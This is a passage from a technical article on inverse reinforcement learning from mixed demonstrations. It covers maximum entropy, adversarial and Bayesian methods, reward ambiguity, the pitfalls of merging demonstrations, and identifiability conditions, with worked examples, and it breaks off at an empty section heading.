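# Inverse reinforcement learning from mixed demonstrations of several behaviours

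## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do, such as the GPS traces of taxi drivers or the movements of a robot arm under a person's control. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, high for what the person seeks and low for what they avoid. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Russell posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and Andrew Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

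Most IRL methods assume that every demonstration has the same goal, but real collections are often mixed. For example, some drivers avoid motorways and others seek them out, and a robot's logs may cover several tasks. Methods for mixed demonstrations are designed to recover several related rewards from such a collection, using the data for each reward to help estimate the others. They build on a small number of single-reward methods, which this section describes first.

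### The problem in formal terms

Work on IRL usually describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. The MDP also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

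$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. The state could hold the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, the actions are degrees of braking and acceleration, and the driver's reward trades safety against speed. Researchers can't observe that reward, but they have demonstrations, also called trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. In this example, they come from cars on entry ramps. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a Markov decision process with the reward missing, plus a set of demonstrations, and looks for the reward that best explains them.

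Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward, rather than fitting a policy directly to the driver's recorded actions, because a copied policy is tied to the conditions in which the driver acted. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) pointed out that blindly following an expert's path down a highway fails because the traffic is different each time. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general point that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a policy useless while the reward still holds. Reinforcement learning can then use that reward to learn a new policy for the new conditions. Abbeel and Ng call the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They also doubted that they could write one down by hand for "driving well", although they could drive.

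### Maximum entropy IRL

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. IRL therefore needs a rule for choosing among rewards. It also has to cope with demonstrators who make mistakes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) supplied a rule that later work has used heavily.

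Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. For a taxi driver, the features might be miles of interstate, miles of local road and hard left turns. A policy's expected feature counts are the average discounted totals of each feature. Its value is $\theta$ times these counts, so any policy with the same counts as the demonstrator has the same value, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact. But many policies can match the counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution over behaviour with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, so that it adds no preference that the data do not require.

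Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through the derivation. Solving the constrained problem puts a price on a mismatch in each feature, and these prices turn out to be the reward weights $\theta$. The resulting policy satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

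and it chooses actions with probability

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. In the ordinary Bellman equations, $V(s)$ is the largest $Q(s,a)$ over all actions. Here, $V(s)$ is a "soft" maximum, which is close to the largest $Q(s,a)$ when one action is much better than the rest and somewhat above it when several are about equally good. If the task has a last step, the algorithm starts there, where $Q$ is just the reward, and works backwards.

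If a state has two actions with $Q$ values of 2 and 1, $V$ is about 2.31 and the demonstrator picks the better action 73% of the time. Doubling both values raises this to 88%. The scale of the rewards therefore reflects how consistent the demonstrator is, and the model treats a bad action as unlikely rather than impossible. Ziebart's later version of the method is called "causal" because each action may depend only on what has happened so far, not on how later chance events turn out.

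Fitting the reward is now a maximum likelihood problem: find the $\theta$ under which the demonstrations are most probable. The log-likelihood of one demonstration is

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big) + c,$$

where $c$ collects the terms for the dynamics and the starting state, which do not depend on $\theta$. (With $\gamma$ below 1 this is a discounted stand-in for the log-likelihood.) Averaged over the demonstrations, most of the terms cancel and leave the demonstrated reward minus $V(s_0)$, the soft value of the starting state. Raising the reward of what the demonstrator did therefore helps only so far as it does not equally raise the worth of everything else they could have done. The cancellation assumes that the recorded transitions occur as often as the dynamics imply, which Gleave and Toyer consider reasonable for large datasets. With a handful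 of demonstrations it is less safe.

The gradient, the direction in which to move $\theta$, is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

If drivers cover eight miles of interstate on an average trip and the current policy covers five, the weight on interstate miles goes up. The full algorithm starts with an initial $\theta$. It then solves the soft Bellman equations, computes the feature counts of the resulting policy, and takes a step along the gradient, repeating until the policy's counts match the drivers'. A neural network can replace the weighted sum, with the gradient of its output replacing $\phi$. The feature-matching argument then no longer applies, though Gleave and Toyer report that the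 method still seems to work well.

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy IRL on the road network around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states. They used more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers and described each route by 22 counts of road types and turns. Given the start and end of a trip it had not seen, the model predicted a most likely route that shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. Always choosing the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best rival IRL method gave 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning a reward at all. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to models of very large populations of interacting agents.

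### Adversarial IRL

The algorithm above needs the dynamics as an explicit table, and it has to solve a planning problem after every change to the weights. That is feasible for a road map but not for a simulated robot with continuous joints. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact computation with adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains two networks against each other. One is a policy $\pi$. The other computes a score $f(s,a)$, which goes into a discriminator, a classifier for whether a state and action came from the demonstrations or from the policy:

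$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Training alternates between the two:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Adjust $f$ so that $D$ better separates the demonstrations from these recordings.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with $\log D - \log(1 - D)$ as its reward.
4. Go back to the first step.

Substituting the formula for $D$ into that reward gives $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the learned score plus a bonus for unpredictability, which is the maximum entropy objective again. If training converges, the policy behaves like the demonstrator, $D$ is one half everywhere, and $f$ equals the demonstrator's $Q - V$. Training never evaluates $P(s' \mid s,a)$, so the dynamics can stay unknown. But the first step has to run the policy repeatedly, including early versions that fall down, which in practice requires a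 simulator.

There is a catch in that result. $Q - V$ measures how good an action is *in the training environment*, so it already contains the dynamics that a reward is supposed to leave out. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

and kept only $g$ as the reward. The terms in $h$ can absorb whatever reflects where a state leads and not how desirable it is. The authors proved that $g$ then equals the true reward up to a constant, provided that the environment is deterministic, that the true reward depends on the state alone, and that the states connect in a suitable way. The restriction to states has a cost. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 892 with it and 1,840 without it.

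### Bayesian IRL

The methods so far return a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed instead to compute a probability for every candidate reward. Their method multiplies a prior, which states how plausible each reward is before any demonstrations are seen, by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that reward. The result, the posterior distribution, shows how plausible each reward is given the demonstrations. This takes a lot of computation, because finding the likelihood for even one candidate means working out how someone with that reward would act. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that the approach had worked only in relatively simple environments. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bajgar, Abate and colleagues tested a new sampling algorithm on several control tasks.

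### What the standard set-up assumes

In their standard form, all these methods assume that all demonstrations in a dataset follow the same reward. The maximum entropy gradient uses demonstrated feature counts averaged over every demonstration, regardless of who made it. Ziebart and colleagues set out to learn the taxi drivers' "collective utility function", with one set of weights for all 25 drivers.

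The methods also treat each task as unrelated to the others. In this literature, a task can be as small as one person's preferences, so two drivers who weigh tolls differently count as two tasks. Maximum entropy IRL and AIRL start each task from an arbitrary point. Bayesian IRL can include outside knowledge in its prior, but in the basic method the analyst must supply it, and what the algorithm learned about one driver does not carry over to the next.

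### Scoring a recovered reward

Researchers can't look up a real person's true reward, so they often test IRL on artificial demonstrators. Fu and colleagues, for instance, wrote a reward, trained a policy on it, recorded the policy's behaviour as demonstrations and hid the reward from the IRL algorithm. Researchers then score what the algorithm recovers in four main ways.

Correlation measures how closely the recovered reward matches the true one across states and actions. A low correlation can underrate the recovered reward, since a reward may look quite different from the true one and still produce identical behaviour. Arora and Doshi note that two rewards which agree almost everywhere, but differ on a few states and actions, may lead to very different policies, so even a correlation of 0.95 doesn't show whether the rewards differ where errors matter most.

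A more practical measure is value lost, which Arora and Doshi call inverse learning error. The experimenter trains a policy on the recovered reward, measures its value under the *true* reward, and subtracts this from the demonstrator's value. This weights errors in the reward by how much value they lose. But a loss of zero does not show that the recovered reward is right. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm can match the expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward, and a wrong reward that loses no value in one environment may lose a lot in another.

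Task success is the share of attempts in which the trained policy reaches the goal, or a similar test of competence. Measuring it requires a way to recognise success but not the true reward, which makes it convenient for robots. It reveals little about how the policy succeeds, so it can miss the differences in style that separate one demonstrator from another. The rules of the simulation can also leak information about the task. Gleave and Toyer describe Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose episode ends when it falls. A constant positive reward for every step before the end is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour, so an algorithm can seem to solve the task whatever it has learned.

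Reward transfer is the most demanding of the four. The experimenter changes the dynamics and trains a new policy on the reward already recovered. Fu and colleagues used AIRL to train a four-legged simulated "ant" to run forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn the ant round and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130.3. A policy copied from the intact ant by an imitation method scored −58.8, although that method had done slightly better than AIRL on an ordinary ant benchmark without transfer. Fu and colleagues remarked that tests without transfer are in a sense "testing on the training set".

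Even so, a low transfer score may reflect a failure of the new round of reinforcement learning rather than of the reward. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained a policy on the true reward, and its score of 315.5 showed how much AIRL could still improve. The test also covers only the changes the experimenters made, so a reward that still works when the ant loses two legs might fail on a slope.

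## Why separate fitting needs many demonstrations and merged fitting misleads

An analyst with mixed demonstrations can split the data by task and learn each reward from scratch, which satisfies the single-reward assumption, or ignore that assumption and fit one reward to all the data.

Reward ambiguity, poor coverage and sampling noise all make it hard to learn each task's reward from scratch. More demonstrations of the same kind reduce the noise, but they improve coverage only if the demonstrators visit new states, and they don't reduce ambiguity. The analyst also has to gather enough demonstrations for each task separately. Merging the demonstrations gives far more data per reward, but the resulting reward may not describe any of the demonstrators.

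### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose that a researcher knew a demonstrator's policy exactly, and the dynamics too. The reward would still be uncertain. In the maximum entropy model, the demonstrator chooses each action with probability $\exp(Q - V)$. Taking logarithms and writing out $Q$ gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] - V(s),$$

and therefore

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

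The researcher knows everything on the right side of the formula except $V$, the soft value of each state to the demonstrator. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the policy does not constrain $V$. Whatever number the researcher chooses for $V$ in each state, a demonstrator with the reward $r$ computed from the formula will follow exactly the observed policy.

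Adding the discounted next value to this reward gives $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$. Exponentiating $Q$ and summing over the actions gives $\exp V(s)$, because the probabilities sum to one, so the chosen $V$ satisfies the soft Bellman equations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that these equations have only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so $V$ is the value function for this reward.

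Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ entries. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one for each state.

A small example shows why this matters. An agent lives in two states, X and Y, and can stay or move to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. The agent stays with probability 0.5 when in X and 0.8 when in Y. Two choices of $V$ give these rewards:

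| State and action | Probability | Reward if $V = 0$ everywhere | Reward if $V(X) = 0$, $V(Y) = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| X, move | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.69 |
| Y, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Y, move | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.39 |

Both rewards produce the same behaviour. Under the first, staying in X and moving to Y give the same immediate reward and lead to equally good states. Under the second, the immediate reward is one unit lower for moving than for staying, but moving leads to Y, which has a value of 2, or 1 after discounting, so the two options are again equally good.

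Now suppose someone blocks the way out of X, so that an agent who chooses "move" remains there. Under the first reward, the agent still chooses "stay" with probability 0.50. Under the second, moving still loses the extra unit of reward but no longer gains anything, so the probability of "stay" rises to 0.73. No number of demonstrations from the original environment could show which prediction is right.

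The two rewards in the table differ by a potential shaping term. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, does not change which policies are optimal. Along a trajectory, the discounted terms cancel and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can change. In the example, $\Phi$ is $-V$.

Their result holds in every environment because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. If the second reward were written in that form, blocking the exit would change the term along with the destination, and both rewards would predict 0.50. The predictions differ because the table lists one number per state and action, calculated for the destinations before the exit was blocked. Nothing in the data shows how much of the −1.69 is shaping and how much is a real dislike of moving.

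When demonstrators follow the maximum entropy model, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term averaged over next states, so shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. Kang also proves that these models are mathematically equivalent to maximum entropy IRL.

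Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing in advance the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. In the two-state example, setting the reward for "stay" to zero in both states determines all the other rewards, and the prediction for the blocked exit becomes 0.38. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is fair while the dynamics stay the same. Once they change, the forecasts of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.73 conflict, and the anchor gives the right one only if its assumed rewards are correct.

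AIRL instead relies on a reward that depends only on the state. Kang finds that the ambiguity returns if any of the conditions set by Fu and colleagues fails, or if adversarial training stops short of its exact optimum. No state-only reward fits the example, because even odds in X would mean that X and Y are equally valuable, while the preference for staying in Y would mean that Y is worth more. Where assumptions fail, demonstrations of the same reward in a sufficiently different environment can determine the reward up to a constant.

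### States that the demonstrators never visit

The formula for $r$ requires the policy in every state, but competent demonstrators visit only a few states. For example, good drivers rarely get lost, so their GPS traces contain little information about what they would do if they did.

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) worked out what a fixed dataset can establish when the learner can't run experiments. They assume the demonstrator always takes the best action, and look for the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Testing whether a reward belongs to this set requires comparing the demonstrator's actions with the alternatives, and therefore knowing where the alternatives lead. If the dataset never includes some alternative actions, even infinitely many demonstrations don't determine the feasible set.

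Lazzati and colleagues therefore use an inner and an outer set to bound the set of rewards that make the demonstrator optimal. The inner set contains the rewards that do so wherever the untried actions might lead, and the outer set contains those that do so for at least one possible result of those actions. The researchers prove that these are the tightest bounds the data can support.

For example, suppose a commuter always crosses a river by bridge and never by ferry. A reward that makes the ferry trip so unpleasant that no landing place could make up for it is in the inner set. A reward that makes the ferry trip pleasant is only in the outer set, because it explains the commuter's choice only if the ferry lands somewhere inconvenient.

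Their next result, which they call "a bitter lesson", concerns datasets that contain only such a demonstrator's own behaviour. Every reward in the inner set then gives the demonstrator's action at least as much *immediate* reward as any alternative in the same state. This excludes every explanation in which someone gives up immediate reward for a later benefit, which IRL is often used to find. They conclude that IRL is then close to behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. An analyst who is willing to guess can still choose a reward from the outer set, but the data can't confirm that choice. Records from someone who explores more widely solve part of the problem. Once the learner knows where an alternative leads, and that the demonstrator's action leads somewhere else, the inner set again contains rewards that favour giving up immediate reward for later reward.

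Even states the demonstrator visits may not appear in the data until a researcher has collected many demonstrations. In the bounds of Lazzati and colleagues, the number of demonstrations needed depends on how often the demonstrator reaches its rarest state. If a driver passes some junction on one trip in a hundred, a researcher needs 299 trips for a 95% chance of seeing the driver there at least once.

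Demonstrators in the maximum entropy model are less of a problem in principle, since they try every action occasionally. But *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off. Demonstrators who choose more randomly visit more states, but their choices are split more evenly among the actions, which makes their preferences harder to measure.

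*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for rewards that are weighted sums of features, assuming that the learner can compute with the environment's dynamics. With $n$ demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The result does not require the demonstrations to cover the state space uniformly, as earlier guarantees for recovering the weights did.

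The improvement depends partly on how they measure error. They measure a mistake in the weights by how much it changes behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place. If that environment has no toll roads, a mistake in the weight on tolls adds nothing to the measured error. That is reasonable for imitating someone on the same roads, but the theorem does not limit the effect of that mistake if a toll road opens later.

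### Few visits and flexible rewards

Even when the data include a state, they may include only a few visits to it. Suppose a demonstrator turns left at a junction with probability 0.9. The log-odds of turning left are $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, which in the maximum entropy model is the difference in $Q$ between the two turns. The demonstrator will turn left on all five of five visits 59% of the time. The maximum likelihood estimate of the probability is then 1, which requires an infinite difference in $Q$. If one of the five is a right turn, the estimated difference is 1.39. No outcome of five visits gives an estimate close to 2.20. After 50 visits the standard error is still about 0.47, and halving it takes 200 visits in total.

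Errors of this kind enter the reward through the term $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which magnifies mistakes about rare actions. Mistaking a probability of 1% for 2% shifts the reward by 0.69, while mistaking 50% for 51% shifts it by 0.02. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for estimating a policy and then reconstructing a reward from it, and much of its analysis deals with controlling how errors in the policy carry over to the reward.

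Features reduce the noise by letting situations share data. If the reward has a single weight for left turns, data from every junction in the city can be used to estimate it. But each added feature also adds a weight to estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the dynamics are deterministic and the features can express the true reward, no method can reduce the squared error below an amount proportional to the number of features divided by the number of demonstrations.

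Neural networks are an extreme case, although that theorem does not cover them. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) liken fitting a reward network to a handful of demonstrations to learning a probability distribution from a few examples. The network can match those demonstrations, but there is little reason to expect it to be right elsewhere. They observe that hand-made features have helped because they act as a strong prior, since an engineer has already decided what can matter. If the engineer decides wrongly, the mistake is hard to correct with data, and finding good features may take most of the effort.

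### The cost of many tasks

Fitting tasks separately multiplies these requirements by the number of tasks, as Gleave and Habryka (2018) note in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their small gridworld, learning one reward from scratch took at least 50 demonstrations. At that rate, a hundred tasks would need at least 5,000. Xu and colleagues give the example of a robot that must open any type of door, where collecting demonstrations on every kind of doorknob would be too expensive. Computation also grows, because each reward needs its own round of planning or reinforcement learning.

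Pooling records can reduce the number of demonstrations needed without any assumption about the rewards. The 25 taxi drivers in Ziebart and colleagues' study all used the same roads, so any driver's record shows where a road leads. But separate fitting still has to learn whether each driver would want to take that road from that driver's own records.

### One reward for everyone

Merging the demonstrations avoids the repeated cost, but it changes what the algorithm estimates. Suppose that task $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the demonstrations, that its demonstrators visit state $s$ with frequency $d_i(s)$, and that they follow policy $\pi_i$. With plenty of data, and a reward flexible enough to explain any policy, maximum entropy IRL reproduces

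$$\pi_{\text{merged}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_i w_i\, d_i(s)}.$$

This is the average of the tasks' policies in each state, weighted by how often each task's demonstrators appear there.

At a fork in the road where the trip ends whichever way the driver goes, the log-odds of going left equal the reward for going left minus the reward for going right. Drivers on task A go left with probability 0.95, which corresponds to a difference of 2.94. Drivers on task B go left with probability 0.05, which corresponds to a difference of −2.94. With equal numbers of demonstrations from each task, 50% of the merged demonstrations go left, so the fitted reward is the same for both branches even though every driver strongly prefers one.

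An unequal mix doesn't recover either task. If 80% of the demonstrations come from task A, the share going left is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05$, or 77%. The log-odds are then 1.21, far from both task A's 2.94 and task B's −2.94. They are also below the weighted mean of 1.77, because merging averages the probabilities and not the rewards. A car following the merged policy will go the wrong way on 23% of its trips for task A, compared with 5% for the demonstrators, and on 77% of its trips for task B.

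The error grows when drivers make several decisions in a row. Suppose that both branches lead to a second fork, where each driver has the same preference as before. In an equal mix, 9.5% of the demonstrations turn one way at the first fork and the other way at the second. The merged reward gives both turns equal value at each fork, so it predicts this pattern in half of all trips. No amount of data corrects the error, because the state at the second fork does not include which task the driver is on.

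The merged model can also fail at forecasting traffic when conditions change, even though it gets the overall share going left at a single fork exactly right. Suppose the mix is again equal and a toll on the left branch lowers the reward for taking it by one unit. Task A's drivers now go left 87% of the time and task B's 2%, so the true share falls from 50% to 45%. The merged model predicts a fall to 27% because it represents drivers with firm, opposite preferences as indifferent, and indifferent drivers would respond strongly to a small toll.

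The same formula shows when merging is harmless. If all the policies agree in a state, their average is the same policy. If only one task's demonstrators visit a state, the merged policy there is theirs, although the combined reward may lead a new agent from one group's region to the other's in a way neither group would have chosen. Merging also works when the state includes whatever separates the tasks. For example, taxi drivers heading for different destinations can share a reward if the model includes each driver's destination, as Ziebart and colleagues' did. Sometimes a merged policy still does well on one of the tasks. When Gleave and Habryka merged demonstrations from agents that liked silver, gold or both, the result suited only the agent that liked both.

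### How demonstrators differ

Demonstrators who disagree at a fork may have different goals, such as delivering a parcel and going home. They may also be doing nominally the same thing in different styles, which Gleave and Habryka point out is the less obvious source of mixed demonstrations. For example, two people grasping the same cup may weigh speed and care differently. Differences of style are usually smaller than differences of goal, so the tasks can share more.

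Merging is fairly safe when demonstrators differ only in skill and their mistakes are random. In the maximum entropy model, a less consistent demonstrator behaves like a consistent one with a smaller reward. Suppose that an expert and a novice want the same thing, and that their log-odds for the better branch are 3 and 1. An equal mix of their demonstrations gives log-odds of 1.67, which is below the average of 2 but still favours the better branch. Merging is less safe when novices share a habit, such as braking too late, because the algorithm will infer a reward for the shared mistake.

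One person's behaviour can also change over time. A commuter may hurry in the morning and take the scenic route home, and a surgeon may improve over a year of recorded operations. If the state includes the time of day, the commuter's two habits no longer conflict. Otherwise, one person's recordings are mixed, and labelling them with the person's name does not separate the tasks.

### Preferences and mistakes

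Behaviour alone does not determine whether two demonstrators differ in what they want or in how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a strong version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly cannot rule out any reward, because for every reward there is some planner that turns it into that policy.

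Three of the possible explanations are plainly absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The person wants exactly what they do at each moment. The reward is 1 for the action taken and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the largest immediate reward.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and the planner always picks the worst option.

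Observations in other environments can resolve the ambiguity in the two-state example, but they need not resolve this one, because a strange enough planner can account for behaviour in every environment. This also matters in practice for a machine meant to serve someone's preferences without any assumption about their planner. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible one under some reward that can't be ruled out.

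Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a few extra lines of code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy it produces. Each of the three absurd explanations takes only a few lines to build from the policy, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds very little code, so a sensible account of someone's preferences is only about as simple as one in which they want the exact opposite.

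They then argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what they will pay for wine less. This last step is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

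Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a conference submission they describe as promising, makes such an assumption, which simplicity could not provide, by starting a flexible model of the planner close to noisy rationality. The model then adapts to an agent with systematic biases.

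The weak assumption that people do better than chance by their own standards is enough to rule out the reversed explanation. It doesn't rule out the explanation in which people want whatever they do at each moment, because they would then be perfectly rational. That explanation closely resembles the reward with $V = 0$ in the two-state example, which equals $\log \pi$ and describes an agent that doesn't care where its actions lead. Ruling it out requires restricting the reward itself, for example to a short list of features.

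Maximum entropy IRL makes the much stronger assumption that everyone plans in the same way and errs only at random. When applied to several people, it therefore treats any difference in their habits or biases as a difference in what they want.

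## One reward observed in several tasks or environments

Two people can behave differently and still want the same thing. A taxi driver who moves to a city without toll roads will take different routes, even with the same preferences. If an analyst knows that one unknown reward lies behind all the demonstrations, and knows how their settings differ, pooling them can remove ambiguity about the reward as well as noise.

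The two-state example shows how. With $V(X)$ set to 0, the original demonstrations fit any value of $V(Y)$. Now a researcher blocks the way out of X and watches the same agent. Both actions lead back to X, so they have the same future, and the log-odds of staying equal the difference in immediate reward. By the reward formula, this difference is

$$r(X,\text{stay}) - r(X,\text{move}) = \gamma V(Y) = 0.5\,V(Y).$$

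If the agent stays with probability 0.73, the log-odds are 1 and $V(Y)$ must be 2. Only the second of the two rewards in the earlier table fits.

In the blocked environment, the agent should stay in Y with probability 0.85 under the second reward, up from 0.80. If its behaviour is clearly different, the two sets of demonstrations do not share a reward of this form. This can happen if the reward depends on where the agent lands as well as the action it chooses, because blocking the exit then changes the reward too.

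### Which pairs of environments are enough

Cao and colleagues turned this argument into a general result. Suppose that two demonstrators share a reward but act under dynamics $P_1$ and $P_2$, with discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The reward formula must give the same answer for both of them:

$$\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[V_1(s')] = \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_{P_2}[V_2(s')].$$

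There is one such equation for each state-action pair. The unknowns are the values $V_1$ and $V_2$, or $2n$ numbers for $n$ states. Solving for them gives the reward.

One degree of freedom always survives. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises $V_1$ by $c/(1-\gamma_1)$ and $V_2$ by $c/(1-\gamma_2)$ and changes nobody's behaviour. The best possible outcome is therefore that the equations fix everything else. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the table of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from each state to each other state in environment $i$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

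$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & -(I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}) \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & -(I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}) \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. In the two-state example, the 4 × 4 matrix has the required rank of 3. A lower rank means that some shaping term in the first environment equals a shaping term in the second, and neither demonstrator's behaviour can reveal it. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the failure in the same way.

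Observing agents with different discount factors in the same environment can also identify the reward. In the two-state example, an agent with a discount factor of 0 cares only about immediate reward. It would stay in X with probability 0.50 under the first reward and 0.73 under the second, so watching it would distinguish the two rewards just as well as blocking the exit did. In general, a second discount factor is enough when the agent's actions affect the future in sufficiently varied ways. Specifically, the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action must be constants. Rolland and colleagues point out that exactly the same condition is needed to recover a reward from one demonstrator when the reward is known to depend only on the state.

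Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted a reward to one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, starting the fit from six different points. Each fitted reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When they added the policy of a second agent with a discount factor of 0.25, all six runs recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues confirmed the rank condition in 100 random problems and in a 100-square gridworld where moves sometimes go astray. In the gridworld, they confirmed it both when they varied the rate of stray moves and when they varied only the discount factor.

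In these tests, the algorithm received the exact policies and discount factors. Finding out how heavily a person discounts the future is much harder than rebuilding a maze, and a wrong guess causes errors in the recovered reward.

A deadline can sometimes provide the variation within a single environment, because an agent with two steps left plans differently from one with ten. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result on this case by Kim and co-authors. Suppose moves are deterministic, and the agent can stay put in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ moves. A researcher who knows the final reward and how the policy changes as the deadline approaches can then determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the horizon is at least $d+1$ steps.

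### Environments that barely differ

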